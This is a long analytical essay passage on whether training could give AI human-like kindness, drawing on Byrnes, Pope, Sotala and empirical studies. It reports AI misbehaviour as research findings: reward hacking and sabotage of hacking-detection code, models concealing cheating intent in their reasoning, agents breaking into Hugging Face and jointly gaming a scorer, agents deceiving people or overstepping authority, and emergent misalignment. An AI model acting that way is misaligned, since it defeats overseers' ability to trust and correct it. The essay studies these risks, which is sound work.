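Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a reply to Soares, argues that people constantly simulate one another to cooperate. Two people can pick up a table without discussing who takes which end, because each can guess what the other would agree to. Sotala hypothesizes that kindness requires adding only a reward for imagining the other person getting what they want. In his account, evolution set complicated rules for when people feel love, envy or fear, but the motive behind kindness is simple. To follow instructions, an AI has to predict what people want, so it would already have most of what kindness requires.

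Better simulation would not supply the reward by itself. Yoshida and Man's agents, for example, could see a starving partner but ignored it. Sotala may be right that developers need to add only one thing, but that thing would have to make the AI care about the right people to the right degree.

Sotala acknowledges that people seem to rely on their similarity to each other when simulating one another. But he points out that language models simulate people decently with a very different architecture, and that some autistic people learn explicit rules for predicting others until they do it better than people who never needed rules. These are good examples of understanding people without relying on similarity, but they are weaker evidence about caring, because autistic people also have human drives. A commenter raised a related doubt, that kindness may seem simple only because we don't notice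 the built-in circuitry behind it. Another suggested that anyone who thinks kindness is simple should try to write it as code.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* goes further than Sotala and argues that empathy arises by default in brains like those of mammals. On this account, an animal's brain learns to predict rewards from its picture of the world. In that picture, an injury to another animal resembles an injury to itself, so what it has learned to predict for its own injuries carries over to the other animal's. *Against empathy-by-default* rejects this view, and a small example shows why the prediction might not keep carrying over.

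Let a learner predict pain by adding the weights of whatever features are present: "injury", "self" and "other". All weights start at zero. When the learner itself is injured, the pain is 1, and gradient descent splits the credit equally, so "injury" and "self" each get a weight of 0.5. The first time the learner sees another agent injured, it predicts a pain of 0.5, which resembles empathy. But no pain follows. After enough injuries of both kinds, the weights satisfy

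injury + self = 1 and injury + other = 0,

and the learner predicts no pain when others are hurt. Something has to stop it from learning this distinction, as the pause in learning does in Byrnes's circuit.

A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* accepts that empathy may depend on a quirk of architecture and treats the quirk as a design requirement. The accidents of our ancestral environment affected human kindness only through the design of human minds. If developers understood that design, they could reproduce the relevant parts in a network without copying neurons or DNA. Carauleanu and colleagues took a crude step in this direction by trying to make a model represent itself and others similarly. The commenter's proposal is a good answer to the claim that AI can't use evolution's shortcut. But it requires developers to match part of the architecture as well as the surroundings, whereas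 alephwyr hoped that matching the surroundings would be enough.

### Do efficient learners converge?

Cannell thinks architecture matters much less. In his simbox essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he says that what a general learner becomes depends on its objective, its architecture and its data. He expects all highly intelligent systems to have broadly similar primary objectives, since gaining knowledge and power helps with almost any goal. Architecture doesn't constrain them strongly because learning can reorganise it. For example, brain areas that normally handle vision can learn to handle echoes in blind people. Differences between learners would therefore come mainly from their data, and an AI that grew up in human culture would learn from human data.

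He also expects such an AI to share many human biases, and there is some evidence for this. People do badly on a logic puzzle about cards with numbers and colours, but much better when the same puzzle is about catching under-age drinkers. Cosmides and Tooby took this as evidence of an innate ability to detect cheats. In an informal test, an OpenAI language model from 2022 failed an abstract version ten times out of ten, but solved a version about hands on hot stoves nine times out of ten. Life in ancestral villages had not shaped the model's architecture, although the model may have picked up the pattern from human writing.

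Two learners can share biases in reasoning and still want different things. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out, reward signals direct young humans to faces and voices and young squirrels to acorns, so a child and a squirrel exploring the same garden would gather different data. The data can't determine most of the outcome on their own when the reward function helps determine which data the learner gathers.

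Cannell's argument also concerns efficient learners, and today's networks may not qualify. Notes that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in June 2026 estimate that humans need thousands to millions of times less data. The notes use a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022), which predicts a language model's loss as

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and *L*₀, *a* and *b* are constants. The study estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. For a model that makes the best use of its computation, the term with *N* is β/α ≈ 0.82 times the term with *D*. An infinitely large network would remove the first term, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The network would then need only 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data. Size alone would not come close to closing the gap.

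*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that part of the gap between networks and people comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years learning to see and move. *LLM catapult* speculates that very large networks might generalise as people do if developers trained them at very high learning rates on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. If that worked, changing how networks are trained could remove much of the difference between them and people without making their architecture more brain-like.

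### Is AI training more like evolution or childhood?

Some pessimism about AI training rests on a comparison with evolution. Selection for reproductive success produced people who use contraception, so training for kindness might produce an AI that abandons kindness once it can. Pope thinks a person's own learning is a much better comparison.

| | Human evolution | Human lifetime learning | AI training |
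|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | The connections in one brain | The weights of one network |
| What guides the change | Reproductive success | Innate drives and errors in prediction | A loss or reward that developers choose |
| How it affects values | Indirectly, by building brains and drives | Directly | Directly |
| Evidence from humans | One species | Billions of people | None |

His main reason is that values form in similar ways in brains and neural networks. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking, as experience changes a brain, whereas evolution changes only the genome. Brains and networks also have far more adjustable parts than a genome, and the number of such parts strongly affects how a system learns.

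Pope also argues that people learning values are better evidence than human evolution. The human species evolved only once, under conditions nobody can observe. But people are learning values all the time, and researchers can study them and even change their circumstances, as the Bucharest project did.

He adds that evolution could never have made people care about genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so no mutation could have attached a desire to it. People do form concepts of dogs and parents, and they come to care about dogs and parents. An AI that already has a concept of kindness is more like a child with a concept of dogs, so the contraception example is weak evidence that it could not learn to care about being kind.

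Pope thinks people's values have an understandable connection to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and Pope doubts that great power would change this. But he doesn't think lifetime learning makes people want whatever their drives reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them as much pleasure as possible but killed a member of their family. He roughly estimated that human learning should get 60 per cent of the weight, and evolution 4 per cent, in predicting how an AI's values relate to its training. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

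If Pope is right, human upbringing is better evidence for the proposal than human evolution, and there is less reason to re-run evolution. Developers already do part of what evolution did when they choose the architecture and reward function. Yudkowsky has objected that gradient descent on an enormous network will not produce anything like an evolved human, who starts with perhaps 7.5 megabytes of information for wiring a brain and then has a childhood. Critics answered that developers would write the equivalent of that information themselves, as they already write learning rules. That is possible in principle, but developers would have to know what to write.

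The billions of people are also less informative than they seem, because nearly all of them have similar architectures and reward functions. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny fraction of possible minds, but replies that evolution provides an even narrower sample. That makes upbringing a better guide than evolution, but evidence from raising chimpanzees and wolves in human homes suggests that it becomes less reliable as the learner becomes less human.

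### Is 90 per cent of the distance enough?

alephwyr answered the architecture objection by saying that closing 90 per cent of the distance is worthwhile, even at the risk of making the AI more capable, and that developers could then stop and reconsider. How much this would achieve depends on what the remaining 10 per cent contains.

According to Yudkowsky's fragility-of-value thesis, human values are too complicated to reduce to a few rules, and losing even a small part of them could ruin the future. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might fill the future with people reliving a single perfect experience forever.

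Suppose that human values depend on 100 features, and that developers match each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they match all 100 is *p*¹⁰⁰. But if each miss removes only 1 per cent of the future's value, the average share of value that remains is *p*.

| Chance of matching each feature | Chance of matching all 100 | Average value kept if each miss costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
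| 0.90 | About 1 in 38,000 | 90% |
| 0.97 | 4.8% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 99% |

If developers have a 0.97 chance of getting each of 100 features right, they should expect to miss three. They will almost certainly fail if any miss is fatal, and do very well if misses do little harm. An intermediate case seems more plausible. If five features are critical and missing any of the other 95 loses 1 per cent of the value, the average result is 0.97⁵ × 0.9715, or about 83 per cent of the full value. With 20 critical features, it falls to about 53 per cent.

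These figures also assume that misses are independent, but a single difference in architecture could cause many at once. In the extreme case, there would be a 97 per cent chance of matching every feature and a 3 per cent chance of matching none. The average share of features matched would still be 97 per cent, but that would give little reassurance to someone who cared most about avoiding catastrophe. Nobody has measured *p*, and Soares would presumably expect it to be far below 0.97, especially for features that make people care about someone unlike themselves.

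Kwa offers a different reason for hope. He argues that a list of human values may be fragile, but that the process that produced them is sturdier. A baker who uses slightly less butter still gets a whole cake, though a drier one. Similarly, a small change to human evolution or culture might shift many values a little without removing any. Kwa thinks there is a significant chance that developers could get half the value of a human future by reproducing fewer than 100 features of the process. He admits that the plan would fail if our values depended on a great many incidental steps that nobody could identify.

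A process can tolerate small changes and still fail without a critical ingredient, as a cake recipe does without baking powder. Human variation suggests that the same is true of the process that forms values. People differ in their genes and upbringing, yet most care about their friends and object to unfairness, which is some evidence that small changes are tolerated. But psychopathy suggests that some differences matter a great deal, even between people.

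Yudkowsky and Soares see human variety as a bad sign, because an engineer wants the same result every time. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* replied that their case depends on how sensitive values are to details of architecture and training, and asked for a direct argument that they are highly sensitive. Observing people can only partly settle this, since even the most unusual person's architecture is much closer to the human average than any current AI's.

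## How closely does the training of today's language models match the human case?

Nobody has raised an AI under the conditions that shaped human values, but today's language models are a partial test of whether an AI needs those conditions. These models often comfort people, apologise for mistakes and refuse to help with crimes, although they have had no family, body or ancestral environment. Perhaps human-like conduct doesn't require a human-like history. But the models may also have learned this conduct from text written by people who had such a history, or the resemblance may be superficial.

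### A child and a language model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it to be an assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings from people or other models. They also use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing software that passes tests.

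| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sight, sound, touch, smell, hunger and pain, which change as the child moves | Text, often with images, but no bodily needs |
| Quantity of language | About 100 million words or fewer by the early teens | Trillions of tokens, such as 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) |
| Reward | Innate drives, active from birth | None in pretraining; later, ratings and automatic checks |
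| Social consequences | People remember what the child did and may retaliate, forgive or withdraw | A score during training; an offended user can rarely affect the model afterwards |
| Continuity of life | One body and one set of memories, with constant learning | Weights that usually stay fixed after release, while many separate conversations run at once |
| Order of learning | Attachment and play, then speech, then reading and abstract argument | Nursery rhymes and tax law mixed together, then an assistant's manners, then difficult tasks |

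The estimate of 100 million words for a child comes from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on no more language than a child receives. At about 0.75 English words per token, Qwen3's training text is roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times what a child receives.

Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023) reported that the winning entries in the first challenge outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams also tried to imitate the order in which children learn, for example by starting with simple sentences, but most of them gained little. So a model can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, in almost any order. But the challenge didn't test whether models learned values. A child may hear "say sorry" only a few thousand times, but often hears it just after making someone cry, and that timing may help the child learn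 the value behind the words.

### What a model copies from people

For a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the pretraining loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model then uses the same probabilities to write. If people usually respond to bad news with "I'm so sorry", the model learns to expect those words and therefore produces them.

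A pretrained model imitates the text it was trained on without needing a motive to do so. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing like it happens in a brain. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join him only if they want ice cream too or want to do what he does. People also choose whom to imitate. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

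Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text written by people who had bodies, families and reputations to protect. Their values affected what they wrote, so the model copies the products of those values without being trained in the conditions that formed them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says that because language models imitate people, they behave to some extent as though they had the human drive he calls Approval Reward. This imitation didn't require programmers to work out how the drive functions.

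But human writing also includes cruelty, propaganda and stories about murderous machines. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced their measure of misalignment from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misaligned ones increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A language model may learn how an AI behaves from stories about wicked robots, which a child can read without taking them as a description of how children behave.

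Byrnes guesses that imitation explains about 99 per cent of why a current model behaves skilfully, and he supports this with a partly invented example. In it, a model's probability of correctly answering a difficult mathematics problem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on ratings and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on tasks. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent.

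Even if these numbers are roughly right, they are a poor guide to a model's character. If a model could play a kind assistant or a cruel one equally well, one bit of information would be enough to determine which it played. Later training could therefore add very little to a model's skill and still greatly change how it treats people.

### What happens when success earns the reward?

Reinforcement learning on tasks puts a model in situations that people rarely face. It may attempt the same programming problem hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier attempts and no colleagues who would be disappointed if it failed. An automatic check determines which attempts are reinforced.

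Developers can limit how far this training moves the model by adding a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the earlier model gives response *y* with probability π₀(*y*), and the response earns reward *R*(*y*), then the best possible balance between reward and penalty is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose that a pretrained model makes an honest attempt 99 per cent of the time and cheats 1 per cent of the time. Honest attempts earn 0.5 on average because they sometimes fail, while cheating always earns 1.

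| β | Share of cheating after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, the model behaves much as it did when it imitated people. As the penalty weakens, its behavior depends more on what earns the reward.

Byrnes expects heavier reinforcement learning to have this kind of effect. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is incoherent or grumpy. Human writing contains much more of the lasting kindness than the treacherous kind. Training on ratings removes most of the incoherence and grumpiness, but it can't separate the two kinds of kindness because raters can't tell them apart. Rewarding success by any means then favours treachery. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

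Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, describes a possible small example from a thought experiment in which everyone in the world presses one of two buttons. If most people press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length, or had trained heavily on formal problems, more often chose red. Agarwal does not consider this conclusive, because small changes in wording alter the answers. Choosing red also isn't necessarily selfish, because everyone would live if everyone chose it.

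The best reply to Byrnes is that reinforcement learning makes good conduct rarer only where bad conduct earns more reward. In the example above, if developers detected enough cheating to reduce its average reward to 0.5, its share would stay at 1 per cent for any value of β. If its average reward were lower, its share would fall. A pretrained model can also earn high rewards by acting like a conscientious worker, which it learned to do in pretraining, whereas an AI that started without any human examples would have to discover that way of working.

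Byrnes accepts that better-designed tasks would help. He thinks that training AIs to be competent also makes them somewhat treacherous, and that developers can reduce the treachery but perhaps not eliminate it, because extra resources and power help with almost any task. He leaves open whether language models will keep behaving well as they become more capable. He expects the first AI with fully human-like abilities to be a different kind of system that learns from rewards and doesn't imitate text at all.

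*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's models, even if it came out of the same line of research, so the behavior of today's models is not evidence about it either way. This seems too strong. If developers reached superintelligence by applying much more reinforcement learning to similar models, the way current models respond to that training would be some evidence of how the superintelligence would behave.

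The order of training could matter too. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a learner that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The learner counts how often its environment has rewarded each and chooses based on those counts. The paper calls this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

Suppose the learner starts as though it had been rewarded once for following the rule and once for breaking it, and people then reward it 98 times for following the rule. It now breaks the rule with probability 1/100. If it next trains where only the task earns a reward, that probability rises to 11/110, or 10 per cent, after 10 rewards for breaking the rule, and to 50 per cent after 98. If it had twice as much experience with people, it would take twice as many rewards to reach 50 per cent. But a learner that remembered only its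 latest 98 rewards would reach 50 per cent after 49.

Brennan and colleagues also experimented with small neural networks, but they don't claim language models work the same way. If language models do, a developer who taught a model good manners and then spent months rewarding only completed tasks should expect the manners to fade. Mixing the two kinds of training might prevent this, as long as the rewards for good manners continued.

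### Are the resulting values human?

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm, the models preferred to do nothing more often than the people did.

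In a second study, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not. A model could therefore answer "no" when asked whether to take an action, and "no" again when asked whether to refrain from it. After comparing models with and without chatbot training, Cheung and her colleagues concluded that this training probably caused both biases.

In this respect, a model that mainly imitates text may be closer to people than the assistant built from it. The extra altruism is also hard to interpret, because the model gives up nothing when it recommends a sacrifice.

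Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred how much the models valued each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, as though they had a single scale of value. Developers would not want some of the inferred values, and in some cases models ranked themselves above people. But if a change of wording can reverse a model's answer to a dilemma, its forced choices may not reflect settled values that would guide it in other situations.

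Conversations with real users avoid some of this artificiality. Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined several hundred thousand conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. The values it expressed most often included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. These are reasonable values for an employee, but the study could not show what Claude would do if it no longer had a job.

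### How one bad lesson spreads

A model's good conduct can also be easier to disrupt than a person's. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

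The effect disappeared when the training examples contained similar flawed code that the user had requested for a computer-security class. So besides learning to write bad code, the model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly write it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found patterns inside a model that corresponded to such characters, including a "toxic persona" that strongly affected its behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

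People can do something bad in one part of life without becoming bad in every other. For example, a programmer ordered to write insecure code for a month would probably not come to support slavery. Innate drives may help prevent such a change, since a friend's pain still feels bad after a day of dishonest work. A language model has no such drives, so its character may depend more on what it learned most recently.

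Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing the intended task. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that looks like success, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked.

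Once the model learned to cheat, it behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat made it behave well in conversation but did not fully correct its behaviour when it took actions on a computer as an agent.

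The same researchers found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misaligned behaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. This supports the reply to Byrnes, since heavy reinforcement learning did much less damage when the rewarded act did not imply a bad character. However, the developers had to know about the cheating before they could tell the model it was acceptable.

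In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept it. Brennan and colleagues note that the investigators also found agents refusing, showing restraint and helping without benefit to themselves, and add that these observations do not establish how the agents came to behave as they did.

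METR (2026) had earlier found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have done so. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This fits a system that has learned to care too much about its score better than one with a settled plan to betray people, although the first kind of system could still be very dangerous.

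Punishing signs of bad motives can make the motives harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough pressure, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Its written reasoning became misleading, whereas the robots that evolved to emit less light near food had only withheld information.

### Teaching character directly

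If a model infers a whole character from a few examples, developers can try to choose that character. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles, then trains on the revisions. It also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgements provide the reward for further training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have and explains why.

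Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) tested an open version of character training on three models and 11 characters, including one that cared deeply about people. They combined constitutional AI with text in which the models reflected on their own character. These characters withstood hostile prompts better than characters created through instructions alone or by adjusting the model's internal activity. The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

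One of the 11 characters was malevolent, so character training doesn't depend on any natural tendency towards kindness, and it works for whatever character its developers describe. Hostile prompts are also a different test from months of reinforcement learning that rewards dishonesty.

People normally love and fear others years before they can follow an argument about ethics, whereas a language model trained on a constitution is given the argument first and may never have a lasting relationship. If this kind of character training proves durable, developers will have much less reason to reproduce human childhood. But the training depends on pretraining, because a model can follow a description of a caring person only if it has already learned from human writing how such people behave.

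### Training agents in simulated societies

Some companies want AI to learn cooperation from living with other agents instead. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, started the best-known of these, Softmax, with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. When Softmax launched, Core Memory described it as a ten-person company that was part research lab and part business.

Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines "organic alignment" as a process in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. Its main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs but support the same organism. Softmax plans to train small groups of agents in simple game-like worlds, combine successful groups into larger agents, and repeat this until the agents can form such groups with people. It argues that greater intelligence makes an AI under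 human control harder to keep aligned, but makes an organically aligned AI better at aligning itself.

Agarwal, writing for Softmax, proposes training language models with reinforcement learning from "social evolution". He argues that the models had already read a great deal of code when training with automatic tests made them much better programmers. They have also read about cooperation, but may likewise need to train in worlds where bargaining, reputation and repairing trust have real consequences. The essay reports no results from such training.

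Softmax has published software and games to go with these ideas. In its benchmark Cogs vs Clips, it gave each team a collective score so that members had to cooperate. According to PyPI's *cogames*, a platform called Coworld has since replaced the package for running the game. In *Train, eval, test, repeat*, Softmax now invites people and their coding agents to compete in multiplayer leagues, and promises that the skills agents learn there will carry over into the real world.

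Softmax's *Essays and research* lists eight pieces up to October 2026, including essays, a survey of the field and a reading list, but none is presented as a report of an experiment. The company has also given talks, including a technical overview in July 2025 of how it uses reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation. Overall, Softmax has published much more about what it hopes to do than about whether it works. Even if agents with a shared score helped their team, that would be weak evidence that they cared about their teammates, since an agent that wanted only points would help too.

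General Reasoning, another company, has trained agents to work together, though it aimed to make teams productive rather than to teach kindness. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights to act as a small company. One agent was the chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, who communicated through a message board. All the agents used the same weights and trained on the same collective reward.

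As training went on, the agents reasoned more about one another and offered more help. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. But they did not improve on all of the separate tests of cooperation, where their behaviour varied with the incentives and with how strictly the rules were enforced.

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents treated human overseers. No agent joined a cyberattack or took control from people, and at least 99 per cent refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage of training. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell people outside their organisation what was happening. In the third scenario, which involved whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered.

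The researchers suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. The agents may have become loyal to their team or learned to spend their time on rewarded tasks. In either case, working together did not teach them to keep outsiders informed. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to people, which would at least give those people some influence over what the agents learn.

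## Would an AI with human-like values be safe?

Suppose the matching works, and training produces an AI that cares about much the same things as an ordinary, decent person. Its makers would still have to decide how far to trust it. Most people would lend a decent neighbour their house keys, but few would put that neighbour in permanent command of every army and bank. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to take that much power even if nobody offered it.

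### The only working example

The main argument for human-like minds is that humans are the only known general intelligences that sometimes sacrifice their own interests to help others. Byrnes argues that if humans can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, we won't get a good future whatever we build.

This shows less than it seems to, since a good future could be possible with human-like AIs but still unlikely. Humans have also achieved what they have by living in large groups, with rivals, courts and elections, and a good future may depend on those conditions as much as on human minds. The best thing humans do might even be to build a mind quite unlike their own.

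A more practical advantage is that history, law and fiction describe human failings in great detail, so developers could anticipate more of a human-like AI's mistakes than those of a less familiar design. Byrnes also finds the idea easy to explain, and says that even some people who want faster AI development like it. That matters because a safety plan can only work if the company building the AI adopts it.

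### How people treat the weak

The conditions that produced compassion also produced rivalry, revenge and a preference for one's own group. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that "human preferences", the usual target for alignment, include those of sociopaths and sadists. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

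The most relevant part of that record is how people treat those who can't fight back. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, often after short lives in crowded sheds. Few of the people responsible are cruel. Many keep pets and would be upset to see an animal in pain, but they benefit from this farming and rarely see it. An AI with ordinary human values and similar power over people might be fond of a few of them and pay little attention to what its projects did to the rest.

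People have also extended their concern to the weak. They abolished slavery in countries where slaves could not vote, and they passed laws against cruelty to animals. But these changes usually came after generations of harm, and people who profited from that harm resisted them. An AI might make the same moral progress faster, but it could seriously harm people before then.

### Would decency survive power?

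In the earlier calculation about reciprocity, a player strong enough to do well after a betrayal had no reason to cooperate. If human decency is mainly a way of getting along with equals, it could fail when an AI becomes much stronger than people. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. In 2026 he wrote a dialogue in which a pessimist and an optimist argue about Approval Reward, his name for the drive that makes other people's good opinion pleasant.

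The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly seek status. An AI that wanted admiration as people do might brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adoration than any human can now. The pessimist's second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, because that could really happen. An AI might plan a deception so well that getting caught seemed absurd, and then it would feel no such restraint.

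The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. In the honesty example, too, Byrnes seems to be protecting his image of himself as an honest person more than his reputation. He worries about being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing in public, as long as he is confident that he is right.

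The pessimist doubts that such pride can last without contact with real people who might catch and shame you. People do become unstable or behave badly in isolation, or when they have unchecked power. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as someone who stayed sane and humble. Lee is a weak counterexample, because he had to win elections and deal with larger neighbours, and his government held some opponents for years without trial. The optimist also suggests finding out why people need this contact and adjusting the AI so that it doesn't need it. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of set-up.

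Experiments on power give some support to each side. In the bargaining game that Henrich and colleagues took to small-scale societies, the second player could refuse an unfair offer, which left both with nothing. People typically offer about 40 per cent. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first gives. Christoph Engel (2011) combined more than a hundred such studies and found that people gave 28 per cent on average, and that over a third gave nothing. People are less generous when the other player has no power to refuse, though most still give something.

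Jason Dana and colleagues (2006) studied why people give. They gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave instead, in which case the stranger would never hear about the game. About a third took the $9, although they could have stayed and kept the whole $10. But hardly anyone took the $9 when the stranger would not have learned where the money came from even if they stayed. So some of the generosity came from not wanting to disappoint a person who knew what was happening. An AI with human-like values could avoid that discomfort by keeping people ignorant.

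Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave leaders in a group game different amounts of power. Leaders could increase their own earnings by choosing options that reduced the group's total. They did so more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. However, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

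The second result is roughly what Byrnes's optimist would predict. But some findings in this field have not held up. One well-known study reported that recalling a time of having power made people worse at taking someone else's perspective, and a large project that repeated the study in 2016 found no such effect. The participants in all these experiments had power over small sums for about an hour, and they knew that researchers were recording what they did.

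### A mind outside human experience

Even if an AI had the same values as a human when it finished training, its situation could be unlike any human's. Its owners could copy it, edit it or run it at a thousand times human speed. This would be a distribution shift for the AI, and also for anyone trying to predict its behaviour from what is known about people.

Human-like values could carry different risks in an AI because developers can copy it. Human groups can cope with a few dangerous members because the others restrain them. By common estimates, about one person in a hundred has strongly psychopathic traits, so the large majority of a random group of a million people will almost certainly lack them. If developers make a million copies of a mind that has a 1 per cent chance of having such traits, there is a 1 per cent chance that all million copies have them.

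Copies might also trigger a drive to favour relatives. Identical copies have a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's rule, twice that of full siblings, and nobody could seem more familiar to an AI than its own copy. An AI with an ordinary human preference for its own group might therefore treat its copies as that group and people as outsiders.

Speed matters because even a very reliable person has a small chance of doing something terrible. Let that chance be one in a million per day. Over 30,000 days, or about 82 years, it adds up to roughly 3 per cent. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would live through a million days every day. If their lapses were independent, the chance of at least one in the first 24 hours would be

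1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

No society has ever needed its members to be reliable enough for this.

An AI with access to its own code might be able to edit out its guilt, which would remove another safeguard. People who feel guilty can distract themselves or make excuses, but they can't delete the feeling. Competition could also push an AI's owners to make such edits. Byrnes expects commercial pressure to replace joyous, generous AIs with ruthlessly competitive and selfish ones, even if both kinds started from human social drives.

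Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AI with human social drives would be safe. The easy and reliable argument is that the AI is within the human range in every respect, so everything we observe about people also applies to it. The hard one requires developers to understand exactly how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions, and then design an AI that will turn out well. Byrnes compares this understanding to a whole textbook that nobody has written yet.

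Byrnes thinks developers will need the hard argument, because the AI will certainly be outside the human range in some respects. It is unlikely to grow up in a human body and community. Researchers may manage to copy only the 20 per cent of the relevant brain circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour, and whatever restrains people with great power could be in the part they miss. The AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness in people. His examples are two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was apparently a good person, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers a bad one. Even if there were a clear link in people, it might not hold for a much larger mind.

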